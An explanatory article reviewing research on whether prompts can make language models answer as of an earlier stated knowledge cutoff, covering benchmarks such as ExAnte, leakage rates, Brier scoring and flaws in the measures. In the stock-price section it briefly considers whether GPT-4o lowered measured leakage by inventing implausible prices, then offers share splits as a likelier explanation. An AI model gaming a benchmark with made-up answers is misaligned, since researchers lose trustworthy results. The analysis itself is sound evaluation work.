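# Prompting strategies for keeping language models within a stated knowledge cutoff

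## Why a model is asked to answer as of an earlier date

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the predictions improve. The model picks up knowledge of events as a by-product, because it can better predict the next word in thousands of news reports about an election once its parameters encode who won. Anthropic (2026) lists the training data for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as public material from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. Further training then turned the model into an assistant.

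A model's **training cutoff** is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Without a search tool, the model has no source for anything later. Its knowledge from before the cutoff is not separated by year. The model stores facts from 2015 and 2023 in the same parameters, not necessarily with dates.

A **stated cutoff** is an earlier date that a prompt asks the model to treat as the limit of its knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A model with training data from 2025 should answer "Donald Trump" when asked who the US president is, but "Joe Biden" if the prompt sets a stated cutoff of 2022. The prompt doesn't change the model's training cutoff, and the model may not comply with the stated one. Research papers often call both dates "the cutoff", which makes the papers easy to misread.

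### What a stated cutoff is for

Models are asked to answer as of an earlier date mostly to test how well they forecast. The cleanest test is to ask about the future, wait, and score the answers, but this can take months or years, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Researchers therefore use **backtesting**, in which they ask a model to answer as of a past date about later events whose outcomes are already known, so they can score its answers the same day.

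Testing on past data works well enough with older statistical methods, because the tester decides which data go in. Gao and colleagues give the example of a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. If it is trained on a company's share prices from 1960 to 2010 and tested on those from 2010 to 2015, the result is generally reliable, because the later prices were not in its training data. The same test loses its value with a language model, because the model's training data may well have included the 2010 to 2015 prices.

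Traders can lose money if they mistake a model's recall of past events for skill at forecasting. Signals that language models extract from company text appear to predict the next period's stock returns at least as well as established econometric benchmarks. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), that success mixes economic reasoning with recall of how the shares later performed, and the two look the same in the model's output. Recall may account for much of this success. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites earlier work, the FINSABER framework, in which much of the models' excess return vanished after controls for look-ahead bias and survivorship bias (the distortion from testing only on companies that lasted).

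Models are also asked to answer as of an earlier date for purposes other than scoring their predictions. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mentions BattleAgent, a system that simulates the Second World War and could draw on knowledge from after 1945. The paper also mentions models that predict where a research field is heading, which might name papers whose influence is already recorded in their training data.

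People have a similar problem. Psychologists call it hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable once the outcome is known, and Liu and colleagues trace the idea to Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 work. A psychologist can recruit a control group that never heard the outcome, but the nearest equivalent here is a different model with an earlier training cutoff, which may be better or worse at the task for other reasons.

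### Why later events do not solve the problem

An alternative is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff. The model doesn't know about these events, so it doesn't need a prompt telling it to act as if it didn't. This is the better test where it is possible, but there are few such events to ask about.

The usable period runs from the training cutoff to today, and for new models it is short. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, a documentation page for developers, lists June 2026 as the cutoff for all four models in the company's current line-up, so a researcher in early December 2026 has about five months of events to use. Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025 that this period was getting shorter, because cutoffs were moving closer to release dates and new models were arriving faster. The gap between listed cutoff and release shrank from about six months for Sonnet 4.6 to about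 three months for Sonnet 5.5.

A short window also allows only short-range questions, and skill at those may not carry over to longer ones. Many of the questions are also poor. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site where users write their own questions, more than half of the questions resolved each month from July 2024 had drawn fewer than 12 forecasters. One was whether its author would lift weights that day. Researchers often filter by the number of forecasters, but Paleka and colleagues found that this discards many sensible questions, especially those that resolve quickly.

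Comparing models further reduces the number of usable questions, because a shared test has to postdate every model's training cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with cutoffs from April 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to January 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others), using questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Only the 276 questions that resolved after January 2025 were new to all nine. Another 201 had resolved before April 2024, so every model had probably seen the answers. Questions that resolved between those dates would have tested recall in some models and forecasting in others. The most capable models, which people most want to test, tend to have the latest cutoffs and therefore the fewest usable questions.

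Researchers can also ask models about the real future, but then they have to evaluate the forecasts before the outcomes are known. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) put 1,350 open questions from the prediction market Polymarket to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions had end dates between September 2026 and January 2030. The study measured how far each forecast was from the market price. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it rewards agreement with the market, so a model that forecast better than the market would be penalized for differing from it.

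A stated cutoff is appealing because, if a sentence in a prompt could make a model set aside what it learned after 2015, every question that has resolved since then would become usable.

### How far to trust a published training cutoff

Both approaches assume that one knows when a model's knowledge ends, but the published dates are approximate. Developers give them to warn users where answers may become unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues stress that they are not a guarantee that the model contains nothing later. The date may describe only the main body of training text, while user preference data from a later stage add a little newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no date.

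The term "knowledge cutoff" is used loosely, and Anthropic's own pages give different dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developer documentation lists August 2025 for reliable knowledge and January 2026 for the end of the training data. The Transparency Hub gives May 2025 as the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page, puts the end of the training data at August 2025. The latest of these dates is the safe choice for a backtest, because even facts that the training data covers only sparsely can leak into the model's answers.

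Asking the model what it knows is no better, because its denial is weak evidence of ignorance. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model reported no public record of a meeting. They then added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) saying that its knowledge ran to November 2023, and the model answered November 15 in San Francisco. The meeting was announced only on November 8. Even so, they say they cannot confirm a leak, because the press was discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

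*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's cutoff by asking it 1,713 questions about news events since 2021, scoring each answer from 0 to 2, and looking for dates at which the scores drop. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the drop came in September 2023. OpenAI's declared cutoff was mid-2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that different stages of training added knowledge from different periods. Some of the first drop may instead reflect refusals, since the model declined to answer nearly half the questions about the period between the drops. *Dated Data* (2024) points to a more ordinary cause of mismatches between declared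 and measured cutoffs, which is that newer web crawls contain many old pages and developers remove duplicates imperfectly.

A published cutoff that is too early or too late can make test results misleading. If the model's knowledge runs past that date, a test on "later" events may include some it already knows. The release date is a firm upper limit for a model whose parameters stay fixed, although a system prompt can still add newer facts. If the model's knowledge ends before the published date, it can seem to follow a stated cutoff when it never learned the fact in question. Careful studies therefore run a **memorization check**, in which they ask the question with no stated cutoff and count only the cases where the model shows that it knows the answer.

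Even when a model remembers an event, it may get the date wrong. In an example from Bhaskara and colleagues, a model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai won best drama actress at the 76th Emmy Awards, but dated the ceremony to September 22 instead of September 15. A model that misdates events by a week will have trouble respecting a cutoff that falls within that week, even if it tries to.

### Knowing, using and mentioning

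A memorization check shows that a model has memorized a fact from after the stated cutoff. This is not itself a failure, but Liu and colleagues treat it as a precondition for one. The failure is **leakage**, the use of information from after the cutoff in an answer that was supposed to exclude it. Using the information is distinct from mentioning it.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, a model with a stated cutoff of 2018 is asked in which year Tokyo will hold the Olympic Games. The Games were scheduled for 2020, but the pandemic delayed them to 2021. An answer of 2020 is not a leak, even if the model's training data covers the postponement, whereas an answer of 2021 almost certainly is, even if the reply contains nothing else. A model might also mention that the Games took place in 2021 but still answer 2020 based on the four-year cycle. In that case, its answer doesn't depend on the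 later fact it mentioned.

In the Tokyo question, the wrong year reveals the leak, but leaks often leave no such sign. A correct forecast may come from good judgment, so any benchmark needs a rule for when to count a correct answer as a leak. Leaks are even harder to detect in probability forecasts, because knowing the outcome can push a forecast from 60% to 85% while the explanation stays entirely within the stated cutoff. Li and colleagues therefore look for leakage in the accuracy of the forecasts rather than relying on their wording.

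The usual measure of that accuracy is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many questions. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. If a model's average is far below what it achieves on events it cannot know about, that suggests leakage, provided that the two sets of questions are alike. The sets may differ, and Paleka and colleagues point out that the score depends on how common the events are. Someone who gives 5% to every event in a set where one in twenty occurs can expect a score of 0.0475 without any insight into individual cases.

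### The prompts

The baseline in this research is the **zero-shot prompt**, which gives the task without an example and usually names the date without forbidding later knowledge. Researchers have also tried five other kinds of prompt. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposed one of these, the recall prompt, and Liu and colleagues tested the other four.

- A **cutoff instruction** explicitly orders the model not to use information from after the stated cutoff.
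- A **chain-of-thought prompt** asks the model to reason step by step before it answers.
- A **one-shot prompt** contains one worked example of the behavior wanted.
- A **recall prompt** makes the model restate its cutoff, or list relevant dated facts, before it answers.
- **Self-verification** adds a second step, in which the model checks an answer for leakage and revises it if it finds any.

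## A benchmark for comparing prompts on four tasks

The main comparison of these prompts is ExAnte, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built at the University of Michigan and published in March 2026. They tested all the prompts except the recall prompt on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in versions released between August and October 2024. Those models are about two years old, so the exact rates matter less than the method. Ding, Wu and colleagues have since run two of the four tasks on newer models in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026).

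ExAnte measures whether a model stays within a stated cutoff, not how well it forecasts. An answer is good if somebody could have given it on the stated date, even if it later proved wrong. In two of the tasks, the model gives a single answer, either a stock price or the date of an event. In the other two, it gives a list, either of research papers or of facts about a topic.

The **leakage rate** is the share of questions on which the model leaks. If *k* of a list's *n* items come from after the stated cutoff, the list scores *k/n*. Any score above zero counts as a leak, so a list with one late item counts the same toward the rate as a list with five.

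For prices and dates, Liu and colleagues first ran a memorization check and dropped every question that the model failed. Llama models, for example, recalled almost none of the stock prices, so they couldn't be tested on them. The three main models failed the check on different questions, so their leakage rates are based on slightly different sets of questions. The list tasks have no such check, so a model may leave later facts out of a list because it never learned them.

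A model could also reach a leakage rate of zero by refusing to answer or by saying nothing of substance, so Liu and colleagues added a quality measure to three of the tasks. They define an answer as valid only if it contains no leak and its quality reaches the task's threshold. However, they report leakage and quality separately, not the share of valid answers, so a low leakage rate means little without the quality figure.

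With the zero-shot prompt, the leakage rates (in %) were:

| Task | Questions | What counts as a leak | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock price a year ahead | 1,757 | Within 3% of the true price | 86.6 | 86.6 | 36.2 |
| Date of an unpredictable event: cutoff a week before | 304 | The exact date | 67.3 | 60.3 | 97.4 |
| The same, cutoff a month before | 304 | The exact date | 34.0 | 34.8 | 96.6 |
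| The same, cutoff a year before | 304 | The exact date | 12.1 | 27.9 | 86.1 |
| Five facts about a Wikipedia topic | 630 | A fact absent from the old page and present in the new one | 12.5 | 19.8 | 13.8 |
| List of computer science papers | 98 | A paper first available on or after the cutoff | 82.0 | 66.2 | 78.4 |

### Stock prices

The stock questions cover seven large American technology companies on 251 trading days between September 1, 2022 and September 1, 2023. For each day, the model gets a stated cutoff exactly one year earlier and has to predict the closing price. Liu and colleagues chose recent prices because models recall them more reliably. When GPT-4o recalled Apple's share price, its answers were erratic for dates before mid-2020 and close to the actual prices for dates from 2021 on.

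Apple closed at $129.93 on December 30, 2022. The memorization check asks for that price directly. The zero-shot prompt then places the model at December 30, 2021 and asks for the price a year later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 129.93. An answer counts as a leak if

|predicted price − true price| / true price < 0.03

which for this question means anything between about $126.03 and $133.83. Claude's error was zero, so the answer is a leak. For quality, Liu and colleagues compared each prediction with one published by human analysts and averaged the differences in dollars.

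Most of the leaks on this task are almost certainly real. When Liu and colleagues narrowed the band from 3% to 0.1%, they still flagged 54% of Claude's answers and 43% of GPT-4o's, against 12% of Gemini's. For Apple, 0.1% is 13 cents, and no one forecasting a share price a year ahead gets that close about half the time.

Low rates on the same task are harder to interpret, because some honest forecasts land within 3% by luck. If an honest forecaster's errors over a year have a standard deviation of 35%, which is plausible for large technology stocks, about 7% of those forecasts would count as leaks. Several of the other prompts brought GPT-4o and Gemini down to between 5% and 8%, which may include hardly any leakage. Liu and colleagues accept that an accurate forecast can be ambiguous "in rare cases". Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) go further in *The Memorization Problem*, arguing that once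 a model has seen the true price, any answer it gives is consistent with both skill and memory.

The rule also misses leaks. On the Apple question, it counts both $125 and $5,000 as free of leakage, so a model could pass by shifting the memorized price by 4%. In a May 2025 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues conceded that models might lower their leakage with unverifiable or invented answers, although they saw no sign of this in their results. The published version omits this concession and relies on the quality measure to expose such answers.

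The quality measure picks up some of them. On average, GPT-4o's answers were $72 from the analysts' forecasts with the zero-shot prompt and $491 away with the cutoff instruction, almost four times the price of an Apple share at the end of 2022. But distance from the analysts' forecasts is an odd standard. Nearly all of the zero-shot answers from GPT-4o and Claude were within 10% of the true price, yet they were on average $72 and $66 from the forecasts. This suggests the forecasts were far from the true price. If so, a careful forecaster who disagreed with the analysts would also have scored badly.

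The published leakage rates for individual companies don't match the main results. They average about 66% for GPT-4o, 70% for Claude and 21% for Gemini, far below the 86.6%, 86.6% and 36.2% reported for the whole task. GPT-4o's highest company rate is 84.2%, for Apple, so no average of its company rates could reach 86.6%. The company results leave out Nvidia, but including it couldn't close the gap, because its leakage rate would have to be well over 100%.

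A more likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues calculated the company figures with a 1% band. Their test of different bands gives 66%, 70% and 24% for a 1% band, and Gemini's company average also becomes about 24% if each company is weighted by the number of prices the model remembered. At a 3% band, the same test gives Gemini 42%, compared with 36.2% in the main results. Nvidia may also be missing from the main results. The memorization rates there almost exactly match the average of the other six companies, which would mean 1,506 questions instead of 1,757.

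This means the company figures can't be compared with the main figures. The finding that zero-shot prompts leak heavily on stock prices still holds, and GPT-4o and Claude leak far more than Gemini at every band up to 10%.

### Dates of unpredictable events

The 304 events come from Wikipedia's yearly lists for 2007 to 2022. GPT-4o extracted the events and their dates, and two people then removed any events that could have been predicted, so that a correct date would suggest that the model remembered the event. The prompt tells the model to answer "I don't know" if it doesn't know, and Liu and colleagues regard that as the only valid response. They therefore give no quality score for this task.

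The cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground on January 13, 2012. Given a stated cutoff of January 11, GPT-4o gave the exact date, which is a leak. Liu and colleagues use the same accident to illustrate the task in their overview of the benchmark, but with a cutoff of January 28, when the date was already widely known. A correct answer would not be a leak under that cutoff, so the example is probably a mistake.

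Only the exact date counts as leakage. A model that answered January 14 would pass, although it could hardly have named that day without knowing about the accident. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' statement that any answer other than abstention is leakage. Models do misdate events they remember, so the reported rates probably miss some leaks.

A more serious problem is that the question reveals the event. The model is supposed to be answering two days before the accident, but it is asked when the ship "ran aground off Italy, causing 32 deaths". This contradicts the stated date, and a person given that question on January 11 might well conclude that the date was wrong. A model that names the day may be going by the question instead of the stated date, which is different from failing to set aside what it knows.

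Ding and colleagues print a similar question from their own version of the task, with a stated cutoff of June 10, 2018. It asks on what date rescuers brought twelve boys and their football coach out of the flooded Tham Luang cave in Thailand, but the boys did not enter the cave until June 23. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* avoids this problem by deliberately leaving specific dates and events out of its questions.

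The leakage rates on event dates may not apply to forecasting, because the wording of a forecasting question doesn't reveal that the event happened.

### The effect of the cutoff gap

The **cutoff gap** is the time between the stated cutoff and the event asked about. Liu and colleagues varied it only for event dates, setting the cutoff a week, a month or a year before each event. With the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o's leakage fell from 67.3% at a week to 34.0% at a month and 12.1% at a year. Claude's fell from 60.3% to 27.9%. Gemini leaked on nearly every question at a week and on 86.1% at a year.

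Liu and colleagues suggest that models link events to a rough period rather than a precise date, so they struggle to tell whether an event falls before or after a nearby cutoff. This makes sense because, to know that it should abstain, a model has to recall when the event happened and compare that with the cutoff. A rough memory is usually enough if the two are a year apart, but the model needs to know the day if they are a week apart.

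Newer models show much the same pattern. Ding and colleagues set the cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before the event and found these leakage rates:

| Model | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

At a gap of 30 days, GPT-4o leaked on 34.0% of the questions and GPT-5.4 on 7.2%, but differences in the prompts may explain part of that improvement. Ding and colleagues mixed several wordings, some of which explicitly limited the model to earlier information, whereas the zero-shot prompt in ExAnte only gives the date. The comparison between gaps is more reliable because the model and the mix of wordings stay the same. Gemini is again the exception, as its leakage rate hardly changes with the gap.

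Many forecasting questions concern the next few days or weeks. If the pattern also holds for forecasts, a stated cutoff is least reliable for backtesting on those questions.

### Facts about Wikipedia topics

For this task, the model writes five short facts about a subject taken from Wikipedia's most viewed pages. GPT-4o helped to select subjects that had changed markedly after 2010 and to choose a cutoff year for each that separated old knowledge from new. For example, it accepted deep learning, with a cutoff of 2012, and rejected ancient Rome.

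A language model then compares each fact with two versions of the Wikipedia page, the archived copy closest to the cutoff and the latest version. A fact counts as a leak if it appears only in the latest version. The quality score is the share of facts that the archived copy supports, so facts in neither version lower it but don't count as leaks.

One test item is about the novels *A Song of Ice and Fire*, with a cutoff at the end of 2010. A model wrote that the novels had inspired the television show *Game of Thrones*, which aired from 2011 to 2019. The old page mentioned only a debut planned for 2011, and the new page described the full run, so the claim is a leak.

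In this case the rule works well, but absence from an old Wikipedia page doesn't show that a fact was unknown at the time. If an editor added an author's birthplace to a page in 2018, a model that mentioned it under a 2010 cutoff would be marked as leaking a fact that was decades old. Liu and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens.

The zero-shot prompt printed in the paper's appendix asks for five facts about the topic but states no cutoff. The printed chain-of-thought and one-shot prompts also leave out the cutoff for the topic in question. The overview of the benchmark does show a zero-shot prompt with a date, so the appendix may be wrong. If the appendix is right, the models were given no cutoff in the zero-shot test, and the rates of 12.5% to 19.8% would show only how often a model's usual facts about a topic are recent, not how well it obeys a cutoff.

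The cutoff instruction, which names a year, changed the three models' rates by at most 2.3 percentage points, raising two and lowering one. Ding and colleagues, whose prompts all state a cutoff, found rates of 13.3% for GPT-5.4, 16.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are only loosely comparable, since Ding and colleagues describe theirs as a share of facts, not topics. Still, because the rates differ little between prompts or with newer models, they might come partly from old facts that editors added late, or from mistakes by the judging model.

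The sample also seems to be smaller than the 630 questions listed. Every leakage rate reported for Claude on this task matches a whole number of topics out of 95 or 96, and none could come from 630 questions. In a sample of that size, one topic changes the rate by about one percentage point. Liu and colleagues reported no error bars because, they explained in the 2025 version, repeated runs would have cost too much. Differences of two or three points between prompts on this task are therefore best ignored.

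### Lists of computer science papers

Each of the 98 questions in this task names a field of computer science and a year between 2014 and 2022. The prompt states a cutoff date within that year and asks for the field's most notable papers from the year. Models usually list five or six. An automated search removes titles that don't exist and looks up when each remaining paper first became available. For object detection in 2016, with a stated cutoff of July 1, GPT-4o's list included YOLO9000 and a paper on feature pyramid networks. Both are leaks because they first appeared in December 2016.

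In the main results, 82.0% of GPT-4o's lists, 66.2% of Claude's and 78.4% of Gemini's contain at least one late paper. The share of individual papers that are late is lower, at 41.8%, 32.7% and 35.1%, because a single late paper is enough for a whole list to count as leakage. If each of five papers had an independent one-in-three chance of being late, about 87% of lists, or 1 − (2/3)⁵, would contain at least one. Liu and colleagues define the rate per paper when they describe the task but report it per list in the main results, which makes this look like one of the worst tasks.

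Both figures should be compared with a baseline of about 50%. In the printed examples the cutoff is July 1, so a model that ignored it and chose papers evenly from the whole year would have about half of them late. Liu and colleagues call 50% the "natural baseline". All three models did better than that, so the stated date probably had some effect. But the wording of the zero-shot prompt works against the cutoff, because it asks for papers published in 2016 without adding "before July", and a model may interpret that as a request to cover the full year.

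The quality measure is the share of listed papers that received a citation in the calendar year they were published. The scores were low, at 15.8% for GPT-4o, 22.7% for Claude and 17.5% for Gemini. A paper published in December has almost no time to collect citations before the year ends, so the measure depends on the month of publication as well as the paper's importance.

Liu and colleagues report that higher quality tends to go with more leakage on both list tasks. Comparisons between models in their zero-shot results show the opposite pattern. On the paper lists, GPT-4o leaked most and scored lowest for quality, while Claude leaked least and scored highest. On Wikipedia facts, Claude leaked most and was the least accurate.

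### The effect of memorization

Liu and colleagues also conclude that models leak more when they remember more. The design doesn't guarantee this result, because the memorization check has already removed the questions that a model can't answer. They attribute it to firmly remembered facts being harder to keep out of an answer than faintly remembered ones.

The stock results give this some support. Gemini recalled about 53% of the prices and leaked on 36.2% of the questions that remained, whereas GPT-4o and Claude recalled 79% and 88% and both leaked on 86.6%. All three models recalled Apple's prices best and leaked most on Apple. The pattern is weaker for the other companies, since Gemini recalled Microsoft's prices second best but leaked on them least.

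The evidence is even weaker for event dates. Claude and Gemini remembered almost the same share of the dates, 86.5% and 86.9%, but at a gap of one week Claude leaked on 60.3% of the questions and Gemini on 97.4%. GPT-4o remembered fewer dates than Claude but leaked slightly more. Three models are too few to show how much a stronger memory adds to leakage.

### Testing the measure itself

Liu and colleagues did not test their leak rules on a model whose leakage they already knew. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports such a test for probability forecasts. The researchers planted leakage in one of two otherwise matched models, asked both real forecasting questions, and compared their average Brier scores. The leaky model's measured advantage grew as they planted more leakage, as it should if the measure is sound. Without a similar test of ExAnte, readers cannot tell how many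 of the answers its rules flag depended on later knowledge, or how many leaks the rules miss.

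## Telling the model not to use later information

A zero-shot prompt that only names a date doesn't specify how the model should use it. If a user tells the model that it is the end of 2021 and asks what Apple's share price "is" a year later, the user could want a forecast or the recorded price. A cutoff instruction removes this ambiguity by telling the model not to use later information. It adds only a sentence or two to the prompt, requires no second step, and is a common precaution in economic backtests.

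The wording of the instruction varies. For event dates, Liu and colleagues added one sentence to the zero-shot prompt: "You are not supposed to use any information after this date." *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tests two longer versions, called P1 and P2. P1 tells the model to use only what was public before a given year and gives the date on which its memory ends. It also tells the model to assume it never learned any later facts, even if they "seem obvious or intuitive". P2 gives the same end date but also covers the model's reasoning. It allows the model to think step by step internally, but forbids "referencing or reasoning about" any later information, event or trend. Both versions require an answer with no explanation.

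### Results on the four ExAnte tasks

The table gives the leakage rates (in %) that Liu and colleagues found with the zero-shot prompt and then with the cutoff instruction.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock price a year ahead | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
| Event date, cutoff a week before | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Event date, cutoff a month before | 34.0 → 9.5 | 34.8 → 5.3 | 96.6 → 94.4 |
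| Event date, cutoff a year before | 12.1 → 3.5 | 27.9 → 1.9 | 86.1 → 71.7 |
| Five facts about a Wikipedia topic | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
| List of computer science papers | 82.0 → 86.0 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

The largest drop is GPT-4o's on stock prices, but the ban may not account for all of it. The stock version of the instruction also includes the words "make a reasonable prediction", whereas the zero-shot prompt is only a question about the price. Another prompt, which requested a prediction without forbidding anything, lowered GPT-4o's rate about as much. That prompt had little effect on Claude's rate, so the ban itself probably mattered for Claude.

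The instruction's effect on Claude also varied by company. Claude's leakage fell from 69% to 8% on Microsoft but only from 79% to 40% on Apple. These company figures seem to use a narrower band than the main results.

The event-date results are easier to interpret, because the added sentence is the only change to the prompt. The prompt also allows the answer "I don't know", which makes the instruction easy to follow. GPT-4o and Claude gave that answer much more often with the instruction, but GPT-4o still gave the exact date for 38% of the questions when the cutoff was a week before the event. The instruction hardly changed Gemini's answers except when the cutoff was a year before the event. Yet Gemini leaked on only 5.9% of the stock questions with the instruction, so how well a model follows the instruction on one task doesn't reliably predict how well it will follow it on another.

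With the instruction, a larger share of the paper lists from GPT-4o and Claude included a late paper, but this is weak evidence that the instruction made the models worse at avoiding late papers. GPT-4o's percentages match 73 of 89 lists without the instruction and 74 of 86 with it, a difference of one list with a late paper. Claude's match 51 of 77 and 62 of 77, a larger change, but the share of its individual papers that were late rose only from 32.7% to 33.7%. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 41.8% to 33.7%.

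The instruction was very unlikely to work well here. To leave out late papers, a model has to know the month each one appeared, which the instruction doesn't provide. Liu and colleagues suggest that training text may emphasize a paper's date much less than its content. The prompt also still includes a request for papers from the whole year.

### The cost in forecast quality

GPT-4o leaked less on stock prices, but, as noted earlier, its average distance from the analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491. Claude's distance rose only from $66 to $84 and Gemini's from $78 to $85.

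If GPT-4o was making up numbers to avoid the true price, the instruction is useless for backtesting, because the answers are not serious forecasts even though they leave out later information.

Share splits suggest a more favorable explanation. Amazon closed at about $3,370 on December 30, 2021 and at $84 a year later, mainly because of a 20-for-1 split in June 2022. Alphabet split its shares by the same ratio in July, and Tesla split three for one in August. A forecaster at the end of 2021 would not have known about these splits and would have put Amazon's price in the thousands. If the analysts' forecasts were adjusted for the splits, each answer in the thousands would be more than $3,000 away from them. About 250 such answers among the 1,757 questions would be enough to raise the average to $491.

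So GPT-4o could have scored badly partly because it followed the instruction. Gemini's good score is suspicious for the same reason. Its answers stayed close to the analysts' forecasts, which suggests that it rarely gave a pre-split price, even for dates before a split was announced. The published averages don't show which explanation is right, but a test on companies that did not split their shares could.

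### Facts, word meanings and indirect consequences

The ExAnte results don't show what kind of knowledge an instruction can exclude. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* examines this with three sets of questions.

The factual set has 675 items about facts that changed after 1960, such as who the US president is. The semantic set has 303 words that are new or have changed their meaning. With a stated cutoff around 2010, for example, the model should define "TikTok" as an imitation of a ticking clock, not as a video platform. The counterfactual set has 689 items in which a later event changed the answer but isn't mentioned in the question. In one, the model must answer as of 2015 whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in the UK in 2021. The expected answer is yes, because the Brexit referendum didn't take place until 2016.

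Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to write most of the questions, then reviewed them by hand. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, none of which reasons at length before answering. Each model answered every question once normally and once with P1 or P2. The **unlearn success rate** is the share of questions on which the prompt changed the answer in the required way.

| Model and prompt | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
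|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, P1 | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o, P2 | 86.5% | 69.3% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, P1 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, P2 | 76.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Average, including Llama | 82.5% | 70.0% | 19.2% |

Judging by the averages, Llama did best on the semantic and counterfactual sets, at roughly 81% and 26%. Neither wording was consistently better. P2's explicit ban on reasoning from later events raised GPT-4o's counterfactual score by about six points and lowered DeepSeek-V3's by about three.

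### Why the Tokyo Olympics question is hard

The counterfactual set's main example is the Tokyo Olympics question, for which the right answer under a stated cutoff of 2018 is 2020.

Compare this with asking who the US president is as of 2022. News reports from 2022 name Joe Biden over and over, so the model only has to choose the answer that goes with the date. In the Tokyo question, the model's knowledge that the Games took place in 2021 already includes the effect of the pandemic, although neither the question nor the answer mentions it. To obey the instruction, the model has to:

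1. recall that the Games took place in 2021 because the organizers postponed them;
2. recall that the reason was a pandemic that began after the stated cutoff;
3. work out what would have happened without it, which is that the Games would have gone ahead in 2020.

An instruction to ignore later events does not identify which answers depend on them. The model has to work that out, but it cannot do so in writing under P1 and P2, which allow only the bare answer. Models that reason at length before answering did far better on this set, and Asai and colleagues later obtained their largest gains on such questions by making the model recall relevant facts first.

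The Tokyo question is also one of the easier cases, because plenty of text from before the pandemic gives 2020 as the year of the Games. Other questions have answers that nobody may ever have written down. One, set in 2013, is how often airlines will have to track aircraft over the oceans in 2020. The expected answer is that there will be no fixed interval, because regulators introduced a 15-minute rule only after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in 2014.

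Some expected answers are debatable. For a question set in 2021 about how Nvidia's shares will perform in 2023, the expected answer is "gradual growth", but a sensible forecaster could have been more optimistic. A model that gave a more optimistic answer would not necessarily be using later knowledge.

Gao and colleagues offer two further reasons why the prompts fail. Some of the text models learn from is undated, and the training that turns a model into an assistant may not have included instructions to respect an earlier cutoff.

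### What counts as a success

For the factual and counterfactual sets, Gao and colleagues turned each item into a choice between two answers, one that fits the model's full knowledge and one that fits the stated cutoff. They counted a success whenever the prompt made the model change its answer, even if it changed to the wrong one, so the success rates are harder to interpret than they look.

One of their printed examples shows how this can happen. It asks whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community, with a stated cutoff of 1970. The expected answers are "yes" with full knowledge and "no" with the cutoff. But Greenland joined with Denmark in 1973 and left in 1985, so "no" is correct in both cases. To pass this item, a model must wrongly answer "yes" when it is allowed to use its full knowledge.

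The definition can also count a model as failing when its answers comply with the cutoff, because a model that never learned the later fact may give the earlier answer both times. Gao and colleagues removed an item only if none of three other language models gave the expected present-day answer, which is a weaker safeguard than checking whether the model under test had memorized that answer.

With two options, a model that picked at random each time would change its answer on half the items. The factual average of 82.5% is clearly above that, but the counterfactual average of 19.2% is far below it, so on those items the models mostly gave the same answer with or without the instruction.

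For the semantic set, the model writes a definition, and software compares it with the old and new meanings. It represents each text as a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity (cos), which is higher for texts with similar meanings. Each definition then gets a score for how far it leans toward the old meaning:

score = cos(definition, old) / [cos(definition, old) + cos(definition, new)]

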